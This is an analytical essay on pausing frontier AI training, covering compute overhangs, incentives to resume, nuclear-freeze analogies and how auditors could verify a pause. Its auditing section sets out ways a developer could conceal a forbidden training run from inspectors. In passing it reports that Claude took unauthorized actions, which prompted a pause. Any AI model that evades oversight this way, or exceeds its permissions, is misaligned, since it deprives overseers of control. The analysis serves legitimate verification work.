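The last column applies if whatever stopped resumes at its old rate and never catches up. If construction and research both continue, the first run starts late, but later runs are as large and efficient as they would have been without the pause. If construction stops, the developer stays about 25 days behind its old schedule, because added chips contribute more to the growth than better methods do. The real figure could be higher, since builders need time to get going again, or lower, since part of the fivefold growth comes from developers giving a single run a larger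 share of the machines they already have.

The zero in the first row leaves out the loss to researchers, who have to work without the late model's help for six weeks. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is close to zero for much the same reason that the first row is zero. In the simple formula for waiting periods, where the time lost is *W* × (1 − 1/*s*), losing two to three days out of 42 corresponds to a new model that makes research 5% to 8% faster. Lifland's own calculation is more complex, so this only gives a sense of scale.

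All of these figures depend on uncertain growth rates. If the compute of the largest runs grew only as fast as the value of OpenAI's chips, by a factor of 2.2 a year, and efficiency merely doubled each year, six weeks of growth in both would add 19%, and a year would bring a 4.4-fold increase. Growth could also be faster. Tech Trenches reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate measures capability rather than efficiency, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, efficiency would grow by a factor of nine a year instead of three. Six weeks of growth in both compute and efficiency would then add 55%, and a year would bring a 45-fold increase. The assumed growth rates therefore matter far more for a one-year pause than for a six-week one.

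The calculation also assumes that compute grows smoothly. Chips arrive in large batches, so usable compute might not grow at all during a six-week pause, or might double if a new data centre opens in the fifth week. The chips set aside for the paused run could also speed up research during the pause if researchers are short of machines for their experiments.

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took, as ChinaTalk points out, so a 37% increase in effective compute is a modest gain. If a new generation of models needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, a 37% increase is about 14% of a generation on a logarithmic scale, and a 15-fold increase is more than a whole generation.

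However, even a small overhang can bring some capabilities forward. Suppose a developer starts a large run every January and July, and a dangerous ability requires 1.3 times the effective compute planned for January. Without a pause, the July model would be the first to have this ability. With a six-week pause, the January run starts on 12 February with up to 1.37 times the planned effective compute. If the developer uses all of it, the ability arrives about four and a half months earlier. The developer can prevent this by keeping the delayed run to its planned size and design.

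### Whether the overhang would cause a jump

Critics of the 2023 open letter often made the same argument about much longer pauses. If chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful while nobody trained larger models, the first training run after the pause could be a much bigger step than any before it. Safety researchers would then face a very capable model without having studied the intermediate ones.

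It isn't obvious that new technologies generally have overhangs. AI Impacts looked for them in other fields, and one of its readers expected them to be uncommon because the usual bottleneck is research into the technology itself. The reader thought AI might be an exception because its bottleneck may be compute, which becomes cheaper whether or not developers pause.

The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies differently, treating the recent hardware shortage as very strong evidence against a sudden jump that removes nearly all the obstacles to superintelligence. If developers already want more chips than they can get, hardware will probably still be scarce when the pause ends. This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the worry, but a weaker one against the ordinary version, because chips in use can still be part of an overhang. Albergotti (2025), in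 *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used most of a million Amazon chips to serve customers and switched some of them to training in the evenings. A company that had expanded such a system throughout a pause could move far more chips to training the day it ended, though its service would become slower or more expensive.

How quickly developers use up an overhang also matters, as the same forum post points out. Some researchers expect most progress on alignment to come in the last few years before superintelligence, because they can learn more from more powerful models. If they are right, a rapid catch-up after a pause would shorten the most useful period for their work. Developers could agree to scale up more slowly. For example, if each new run could use at most twice the effective compute of the last, a 15-fold overhang would take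 four runs to use up, with time to test each model before starting the next.

A second approach is to stop the hardware overhang from forming. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a research group, proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but could still make chips that only run approved models. Governments would gradually retire the older chips. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the world's stock of training chips would have to shrink by two thirds each year to keep effective compute constant. Governments seem unlikely to retire chips that fast for long, so a pause of that length would probably need limits on research too.

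The proposal does solve a problem for people who want to pause frontier development but spread the benefits of existing AI. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years. According to the article, today's models could already support years of economic growth, but only with more data centres. If usable compute kept growing fivefold annually, two years of building would leave a 25-fold hardware overhang. Chips that can't train new models would provide the benefits without most of that overhang.

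### The case against preparing during a pause

Preparation makes it more tempting to end a pause. Each week of building and research improves the training run a developer could start if it stopped waiting, while the reasons for waiting may stay the same. In a joint pause, every member also knows that the others are becoming more prepared, and that the first to restart could gain a lead before the rest react. The classic example is the Soviet Union, which prepared in secret before resuming nuclear tests in 1961.

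Developers also face financial pressure not to delay. Some of the technology industry's spending on data centres will pay off only if companies like OpenAI and Anthropic earn enough to pay for the computing, according to Fakti.bg's *US $10 trillion AI infrastructure boom is cracking*, which draws on the Financial Times. Investors have already become nervous. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell by almost 25% in a week, and OpenAI postponed its share offering. A developer with large bills for new chips would find it hard to tell its lenders that the next model must wait for the safety team's approval.

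Competition makes this worse. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week a company holds back gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. She notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* raises similar doubts by contrasting the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for DNA research, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake, unlike the biologists, who had little.

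The financial argument is less convincing for a short pause. A chip that isn't training can usually earn money by serving customers, at least during the day, when demand is high. The Associated Press put the proceeds of Anthropic's share offering at $81 billion, the largest on record. Six weeks of the company's SpaceXAI contract at the full price would cost about 5% of that. Idle capital is therefore a weak reason to end a six-week pause early, but it could be a strong one in a pause of a year or more, especially if demand for the older models declined.

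A developer may also get public credit for a pause that required no sacrifice. The Tech Trenches blogger makes roughly this complaint about Anthropic. If legislators believed that companies were already slowing down, they might see less need for a law. A reader of StanislavKrym's post found a mostly fake pause unlikely, because Anthropic would lose people's trust for very minor gains. That is reasonable if outsiders would find out, but a developer that chooses a pause to fit its construction schedule can do so without telling any lie that an insider could expose.

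A pause that requires no sacrifice is also a poor signal to other countries. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious and then negotiate a joint slowdown. Chinese officials would learn little about American intentions from a pause that American companies would have taken anyway.

### The case for preparing during a pause

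Anthropic says its delay is for improving security and alignment, so one could judge it by whether that work is finished before training starts. Mathur reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. In six weeks, 100 people could do about eleven and a half person-years of such work while others continue preparing the training run.

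In the opening example, suppose the developer needs until 12 February to protect its weights from theft. Without the pause, it would start training on 29 January and spend two weeks producing valuable weights on a system it knows is insecure. The pause removes those two weeks of exposure, even if the developer later recovers all the lost time. A short delay to capabilities can therefore improve safety, but only if the developer wouldn't have waited anyway and the new safeguards are good enough for the model it ends up training. If that model uses 37% more effective compute than planned, it may need better safeguards.

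Continued research also answers one of the main objections from 2023. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose predicted that alignment research would enter another "winter" during a pause, in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because there was no new evidence to test them. Belrose accepted that researchers would still do some good work. If a pause covered only large pretraining runs, researchers could still get plenty of evidence by studying the latest models and training small ones. They would have to wait for evidence about more capable models, a drawback that grows with the length of the pause. The more research developers allow, the less Belrose's objection applies, but the larger the overhang becomes.

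However, a developer that stopped building might lose customers to rivals with more capacity, and then be unable to afford any pause. It could also lose influence over other companies. Amodei argues that a company's responsible practices put pressure on others to copy them, and that this works better when the company is in the lead, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi replies that a company can also set an example from second place.

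Another reader of StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the case for keeping up with rivals. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it develops AI quickly but only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone looks unwise. But every company can make the same calculation, assuming that it is the careful one. This reasoning also doesn't rule out a pause of a few weeks that leaves the company competitive. The same reader noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic may have given up little of its position.

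Fist and colleagues have a broader reason to let construction continue. They want any slowdown to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and they want existing AI to keep spreading at least as fast as it does now. They say a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures, including broad bans on new data centres.

People who want a longer delay can restrict something other than construction. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Even Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company maintained it as progress accelerated. The estimates are very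 uncertain, and the ones for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They are still far larger than his estimate of two to three days for postponing one pretraining run, because the waiting period recurs with every new model and slows the research itself, while postponing a single run leaves research going at nearly full speed.

### Evidence of a real delay

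A real delay and a nominal one can look the same from outside, because in both cases the run starts after the pause. The difference shows in the developer's plans and in what it did with its people and machines:

| Evidence | Suggests a real delay | Suggests a nominal delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule written before the decision to pause** | The run was due to start well before the pause ended | The run was due at about the end of the pause or later |
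| **Delivery and test records for chips and power** | Everything was ready early in the pause | The last parts became ready just as the pause ended |
| **Size and design of the delayed run** | Same as before the pause | Larger, or rebuilt around new findings |
| **Use of the reserved chips** | Serving customers or safety work | Testing the design or generating data for the run |
| **Staff assignments** | Engineers left the project, and preparation slowed | Engineers kept preparing the run at full speed |
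| **Start of the following run** | Later than first planned | Back on the original date |

The schedule is the most useful item, as long as it predates the pause. A company could put any start date in a plan written afterwards. Even an honest plan may be too optimistic, so its dates should be adjusted for how late the company's past runs started. If a developer's last few runs each started about three weeks later than planned, and it says a pause delayed its next run by six weeks, the best estimate of the real delay is closer to three.

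Records of chips and power are harder to fabricate, because suppliers and utilities have their own copies, but they aren't enough on their own. A cluster may pass its tests in January while the data for the run isn't ready until March, and a developer that shows only the cluster's record will seem to have given up two months. The developer would have to show when every input the run needs was ready, because the latest of those dates sets *R*.

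## Preparation under nuclear test and enrichment freezes

The Soviet Union's 1961 nuclear tests are the best-known case of a country using a pause to prepare for its end. In the 1990s, negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty considered banning such preparation but decided against it. The 2013 interim agreement with Iran prohibited only some preparatory steps, which it named.

### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

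The moratorium was based on parallel announcements rather than a treaty. In August 1958, the United States offered to stop testing for one year once negotiations began, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing, according to a copy of the offer in ICAAD's online archive. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested again after that date. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, President Eisenhower responded that the United States was no longer obliged to suspend its tests but would continue to do so "for the time being".

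Time reported in 1959 that Eisenhower had extended the suspension by two months, to the end of the year, over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. He then let it expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) considered the country free to resume testing from January 1960, promising only to announce any resumption in advance. Weapon research, development and laboratory experiments would continue. The United States was also preparing for a possible resumption. A draft government statement written the day after Eisenhower's, held by the archive Nuclear Secrecy, mentions inquiries about the country's readiness to test and the steps it was taking to improve it.

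Nobody inspected either side during the moratorium. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks, experts from both blocs had proposed a verification system in the summer of 1958. It combined seismic, acoustic and radio stations with sensors for radioactive debris and visits to suspicious sites. The experts believed it could detect explosions as small as one to five kilotons, but the governments were still arguing about verification when the moratorium collapsed. Even a complete network would have revealed little about the months of preparation before a test, because its instruments would have recorded only the explosion.

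On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. Preparations had been "secretly underway for many months", according to President Kennedy's address of March 1962, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). This is an adversary's account, but it is hard to see how anyone could have organised so many tests without long preparation. (Johnson puts the American resumption first. That is probably a slip, since Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, four days after the Soviet series began.)

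Preparation gave the Soviet Union a lead of several months. Kennedy announced on 2 November 1961 that the United States was preparing for atmospheric tests, but it would not be ready until late April 1962. He said that over half of the Soviet tests were mainly for developing new weapons, and that the tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, though another series might if the West made no progress.

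Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking its moratorium. In effect it had, but it was less clear whether it had violated any terms. For 20 months the United States had considered itself free to test, and neither side had promised not to prepare. France had tested three times in 1960, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had made an earlier Soviet moratorium conditional on no other country testing.

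Kennedy's lesson was "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also considered stopping tests while staying constantly ready to resume. He rejected this because leading scientists won't concentrate for long on an experiment that may never take place, and large laboratories can't stay fully alert while they wait for another country to cheat.

Ten months later, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States was maintaining its "capability and readiness to resume" at any time. This is compatible with his apparently opposite view in 1962, because he was now briefly interrupting an active programme during talks, whereas he had earlier been discussing a standby of indefinite length. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests continued, so the laboratories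 never had to solve the standby problem.

### Why the test-ban treaty permits preparation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty drops the exemption for underground tests. Under Article I, each member undertakes "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has not entered into force, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

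In 1994, Germany and Sweden proposed that the test ban treaty should also ban preparing for an explosion. Much of the verification system would detect a test only afterwards, whereas their proposal would have let members act beforehand. Many non-nuclear states supported it. France, Russia, Britain, the United States and, to many people's surprise, Australia lobbied against it. They argued that preparations would be hard to define, hard to tell apart from legitimate work and expensive to verify. Sweden's ambassador, Lars Norberg, conceded the difficulty but thought it logical to include at least the direct preparations for a test.

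Iran proposed a simpler rule of closing the test sites and destroying their equipment. Inspectors can check whether a known site is closed without deciding what each activity there is for. Closure would also have spared countries intrusive inspections at other nuclear facilities, which Johnson identifies as an unspoken worry about the German and Swedish proposal. The United States refused on behalf of the five nuclear powers because the sites were also research laboratories. The plan's supporters never proposed treaty text.

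The American government also rejected a ban on preparation because it wanted to keep the basic ability to resume testing in case it withdrew from the treaty to protect its "supreme interests". It gives this reason in its legal analysis, which appears online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* and concludes that Article I doesn't limit preparation at all. A member that sees another preparing for a test can ask for an explanation under the treaty's consultation procedure or go to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't call the preparation a violation.

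Negotiators also had to decide how small an explosion was too small to count. The nuclear powers first tried to settle this privately. The United States wanted to allow a yield equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of explosive, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes, and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China was thought to favour about 500 tonnes if there was to be a threshold. They could not agree, and the limit became zero.

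The zero limit still allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the American analysis, the treaty bans nuclear explosions, not every release of nuclear energy, and the other negotiators understood this after President Clinton announced in August 1995 that such work would continue. The analysis also lists computer modelling and laser fusion as permitted. Indonesia tried to have non-explosive testing banned as well. Evans, in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*, treats the omission of subcritical and simulated tests from the ban as a limitation of the treaty.

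Johnson reports that the nuclear powers offset the zero limit on nuclear explosions with plans to maintain and enhance their weapons by other means, in many cases at greater expense. Exempting this work probably made the strict limit easier for them to accept. It also let weapons research continue, much as AI research can continue through small experiments when large training runs stop.

### The freeze at Arak

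The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) was an interim agreement between Iran and six world powers, the E3/EU+3. For an initial six months, it limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for some sanctions relief while the parties negotiated a lasting settlement. Iran agreed not to make "any further advances of its activities" at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants, or at an unfinished reactor near Arak that could have produced plutonium for a bomb.

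On its own, "further advances" would have been as vague as "pausing training". A footnote therefore listed what Iran would not do at Arak: commission the reactor, bring fuel or heavy water to the site, produce more fuel, test additional fuel, or install the remaining components. (Heavy water is a form of water that this kind of reactor needs in order to run.)

The agreement had similar lists for the enrichment plants. Iran would not install additional centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, or feed uranium into installed but idle ones. It could replace existing centrifuges with others of the same type, but its workshops would make new ones only to replace damaged machines. This kept Iran from stockpiling centrifuges for use after the agreement ended. Iran could continue enrichment research at its current level as long as the research wasn't designed to accumulate enriched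 uranium.

A dispute about Arak began within days. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told parliament that Iran would produce no new fuel and install nothing new, "but construction will continue there". France's foreign ministry replied that the agreement meant "the end of all work at this reactor", as China Daily (2013) reported. The American position was closer to Iran's. The State Department's spokeswoman said that a road or an outbuilding was "something different" from work on the reactor, and repeated the list of forbidden steps, according to a briefing transcript republished by ENEWSPF (2013).

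The list supports the American reading, because it doesn't mention roads or buildings. But it left a gap: Iran could have made reactor components elsewhere and installed them after the six months, according to experts quoted in Reuters' *Iran nuclear deal gap may allow offsite reactor work* (2013). They expected the effect to be small if Iran kept its other promises. Even with finished parts, the reactor would still have needed fuel before it could run. In Daily Alert's *Iran to Continue Building at Arak Nuclear Site Despite Deal* (2013), Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector for the United Nations, objected that continued building made little technical sense if the final settlement was going to dismantle or redesign the reactor.

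It is unclear how much the freeze delayed the reactor. Iran had said the reactor could open as soon as 2014, but it was originally due in 2009, and Iran had installed no major components between August and November 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Some of the apparent delay might have happened without the freeze, as with a data centre that is behind schedule.

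Verification was much stronger than in 1958. American officials said in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan of the P5+1 and Iran's First Step Nuclear Agreement* that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would visit Arak every month instead of every three months, and the enrichment plants every day instead of about once a week. Inspectors could also visit the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. The plan did not list workshops for reactor parts, so the off-site gap at Arak remained.

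The inspectors could confirm each listed step separately. When the freeze took effect on 20 January 2014, they reported that Iran had installed no new components at Arak and had not brought fuel or heavy water to the reactor, according to The Iran Primer's *Day 1 of Nuke Deal*. In July 2014, the American government judged that Iran had carried out its commitments, and the parties extended the six-month freeze. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), they reached a full agreement in July 2015 and it took effect on 16 January 2016, so the freeze lasted almost two years.

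### What an AI pause could borrow

The most useful idea for AI is the Arak list. Suppose a developer has a half-finished data centre, and the parties to a pause want construction to continue without letting the developer get ready for a frontier run there. They could translate the footnote roughly as follows:

| Step at Arak | Status under the plan | Possible counterpart at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
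| **Commissioning the reactor** | Halted | Starting the frontier run |
| **Bringing fuel or heavy water to the site** | Halted | Copying the run's data or a starting checkpoint to the cluster |
| **Producing more fuel** | Halted | Generating synthetic data for the run |
| **Testing additional fuel** | Halted | Rehearsing the run with its real data and code |
| **Installing the remaining components** | Halted | Connecting the fast network between chips |
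| **Building roads and outbuildings** | Not mentioned | Finishing offices, cooling and power lines |
| **Making components elsewhere** | Not mentioned | Assembling and testing racks at a supplier's factory |

Inspectors can check most of these steps without judging anyone's intentions. The parties should specify whether off-site assembly is allowed, because a supplier could otherwise have complete racks ready to deliver on the day the pause ends. If they also want to prevent an overhang, they could copy the centrifuge rule and allow new chips only as replacements for broken ones.

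Readiness to resume is a hedge against cheating, and it may persuade a cautious company or government to join a pause. In 1961, the less prepared side needed months to respond. But readiness also helps a party that cheats, so the parties would do better to agree on how ready each may be than to let each decide in secret. Kennedy's objection to a long standby is weaker for AI, because engineers can keep their skills, and chips can earn money, by serving customers and running permitted experiments. A developer could therefore stay ready for years at little cost, and might need only days to restart.

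The first moratorium also shows that an informal promise may guarantee little. From January 1960, the United States no longer promised to refrain from testing, though it had not resumed. A company's voluntary pause can become equally uncertain. Eisenhower promised to announce any resumption in advance, whereas OpenAI gave no advance notice when it resumed training in October 2026.

Informal pauses can still lead to stronger agreements. Johnson argues that the Soviet, French and American moratoria of the early 1990s helped bring about the test-ban negotiations. Senators found the first American moratorium easier to support because it lasted only nine months and left room for up to 15 safety tests. France resumed testing in 1995, but the treaty was still ready the following year. A short AI pause with exemptions might likewise be a useful first step, though nobody should rely on it for long.

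### Where the comparison fails

The test-ban treaty can leave preparation unrestricted partly because an explosion is hard to hide. When North Korea carried out a small test in 2006, 20 monitoring stations detected it, although the system was only 60% complete. A training run produces no seismic wave or radioactive gas. It does draw power and give off heat, but so do chips that are serving customers. If an AI pause permits all preparation, there may be no equally clear sign when someone breaks it. The Iranian plan is therefore a better model, because inspectors monitored the preparation itself. Unlike an explosion, a frontier training run takes weeks, so inspectors who discover one early enough can stop it before the model is finished.

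Chips also have far more civilian uses than the equipment at a test site. Nuclear technology has some, and Iran said the Arak reactor was for making medical isotopes, but the Iranian plan covered a small number of known facilities, whereas companies use AI chips every day for ordinary services. The United States would not close its test sites, because researchers also used them, and the owner of a data centre with millions of customers has a much stronger case for keeping it open. A rule that allowed only replacement chips would stop those services from growing.

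Nuclear negotiators could end their argument over thresholds by choosing zero, because there is a reasonably clear physical difference between a subcritical experiment and a nuclear explosion. AI training has no such dividing line, since a small experiment and a frontier run adjust weights in the same way and differ mainly in scale. A limit of zero would ban training even a spam filter, so negotiators of an AI pause would have to agree on a number above zero.

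## Checking a pause from inside a company

Anyone checking an AI pause has to rely mainly on records, most of which the developer keeps, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or running one for customers. At Arak, by contrast, an inspector could look at the reactor and see whether a part was missing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said it is "always hard to tell from the outside if a lab is sincere about pausing". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which took the remark from The Verge, added that OpenAI's account of its August pause was self-reported. Hobbhahn's point is hard to dispute, though he has an interest in making it because Apollo wants to work inside AI companies as an evaluator.

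### The records an auditor needs

An auditor would start with an inventory of every AI chip the developer owns or rents. The easiest way to hide a training run is to leave some chips off this list, so the auditor should compare it with suppliers' delivery records and cloud companies' bills. Anthropic, for example, buys computing capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and each of them knows what it delivered.

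The job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, logs who started each job, when it ran and on which chips. The auditor also needs the code and settings each job loaded, because a job's name is weak evidence of what it did. A record of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, should list every checkpoint, its date and the checkpoint it came from. A long training run almost always leaves checkpoints, because engineers need them to restart after a failure. The auditor can look for unlisted ones among the large files in storage.

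Power and network data are a useful check on the scheduler's logs because they come from separate equipment. If the logs show a cluster as idle while its meters show it drawing nearly full power, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

Interviews can help an auditor learn about plans and intentions. The auditor could ask several engineers separately when the run was due to start and what they have worked on since. Staff assignments are a concrete topic for these interviews. After its incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work, so there should be a record of when it met them.

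The auditor also needs enough time to notice missing data. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI had invited them and they praised the access it eventually gave, so the gaps may not have been deliberate. An auditor limited to two days could still have left with an incomplete record.

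Some pauses can be checked with only one or two of these records. To check Anthropic's pause of its higher-risk RL environments, an auditor would have needed a list of the paused environments and a log of the environments each job loaded. The amount of computing was irrelevant. Axios reported that most RL had resumed by 31 August but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools, so the list would also have needed the date each environment returned to use.

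### Compute accounting step by step

Compute accounting matches the capacity of a set of chips against a record of the jobs that ran on them. Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed. In a six-week pause of 3,628,800 seconds, they can perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,628,800 ≈ 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the pause forbids any training run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Such a run would take about 6.9% of the chips' total capacity over the six weeks, so the auditor has to account for about 93% of that capacity to rule out a run. The developer could do the run on all the chips in just under three days, or on about 6,900 of them over the whole six weeks.

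The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in the pause. Here that gives 100.8 million chip-hours.
2. Add up the chip-hours of every job in the scheduler's logs, and confirm a sample of the jobs from their code, checkpoints and power use.
3. Add the time when chips were idle or under repair, using the meters and repair records.
4. Subtract both from the total to find the unexplained chip-hours.
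5. Convert the remainder into FLOP and compare it with the smallest forbidden run.

The result might look like this, with invented shares:

| Use in the developer's records | Share of chip-hours | Training it could conceal at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Serving customers** | 60% | 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Small experiments** | 20% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Safety work and evaluation** | 8% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
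| **Repairs and hardware tests** | 7% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Unexplained** | 5% | 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The unexplained 5% of chip-hours could be enough for a forbidden run, although it appears too small at the average utilisation of 40%. Engineers might run a hidden job more efficiently, and at 55% utilisation the same chip-hours would be just enough for 10²⁵ FLOP. Many chips can also do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, which would halve the chip-hours a hidden run needs. An auditor should therefore assume the best performance a cheater could plausibly achieve, and ask the developer to explain more than 93% of chip-hours.

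The required share also depends on the limit and the developer's size. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the illustrative clause, the auditor would need to explain only about 31% of the example cluster's capacity. The share rises to 99.3% with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer has a million chips. Ordinary breakdowns can easily take up more than the remaining 0.7%. Meta's training of Llama 3 was productive just over 90% of the time, and an auditor of a similar cluster would have to confirm that the chips did nothing useful during most of the rest.

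A limit on lineage compute is even harder to check this way. If the developer already has a checkpoint trained with 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden run needs only another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to bring it to the clause's limit, which would take about 3.4% of the capacity. The auditor therefore has to know which checkpoints exist before deciding how large an unexplained remainder to accept.

### Work that the pause allows

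In the example, each of the four labelled uses is large enough to hide a forbidden run. The developer could account for every chip-hour and still be training its next model under the label "small experiments". A thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP each would be harmless separately, but if each one starts from the weights of the one before, together they are a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The chain would show up in the record of saved weights but not in a list of jobs and their sizes.

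Serving customers is the largest use of chips and probably the hardest to check. An auditor could estimate how many chips it needs from the number of tokens that customers paid for, but the estimate depends on how efficiently the chips generate text. If serving those tokens takes 60,000 chips running at 10% of their peak speed, it would take only 50,000 at 12%. That 10,000-chip difference is more than the 6,900 needed for the hidden run, so the auditor would have to measure efficiency to within less than two percentage points. The count of paid tokens also leaves out text that the developer's own staff generate, some of which may later become RL training data.

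Random checks are more promising. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9% of the chip-hours, so if an auditor picks 65 chip-hours at random and checks what the chip was doing in each, there is about a 99% chance that at least one belongs to the run. The auditor still has to recognise the run, which means reading the code and finding out where the weights went. The method also fails if the run used chips that were never in the inventory.

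Total compute use is a poor guide to whether a developer has paused. Even an honest developer's clusters may stay as busy as before if they switch from pretraining to other work.

### What the outside reviews examined

METR's review of Anthropic came closest to the access an auditor would need. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company let METR see training and compute data, see results from unreleased models, and interview staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was able to publish approximate dates for when three unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. An evaluator who can learn when training runs ended can presumably also learn whether a new one has started.

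Those dates also give a little outside evidence about Anthropic's summer pause. At least one model finished training in the weeks around it, which fits the company's account that it withdrew some RL environments but did not stop all training.

Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This problem should be smaller for a pause. If a company has announced that it will not train before January, an evaluator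 can confirm in one sentence that it is keeping to that commitment, without revealing how the model works.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the computers they used stayed on the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected future reviews to be more transparent.

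The two researchers were probably in the building for part of OpenAI's two-week RL pause, but they were studying its monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. They later said candidly that they had not verified the fixes. They had seen the weaknesses themselves but had only OpenAI's account of how it fixed them. To confirm that a company has met a condition for ending a pause, a reviewer has to come back after the company has finished the work.

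### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says their tasks could include verifying that the company "is keeping its safety commitments", and Anthropic expects them to observe models during training. A pretraining delay is a safety commitment, so evaluators could be asked to verify one. However, Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

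The evaluators' assignments are narrower. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Neither job involves looking for a training run. METR is better placed to look for one. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This team is separate from METR's review of the company's speed. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

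Two of the limits on METR's access affect compute accounting: it can't see customer data or model architecture. Without customer data, METR may be unable to confirm that chips labelled as serving customers are doing so, unless Anthropic gives it totals without the contents. If the limit on architecture covers the number of active weights, METR can't use the rule of thumb based on weights and tokens and has to estimate a run's compute from the hardware alone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as too sensitive to publish, but as the kind of material evaluators should be able to see on the public's behalf.

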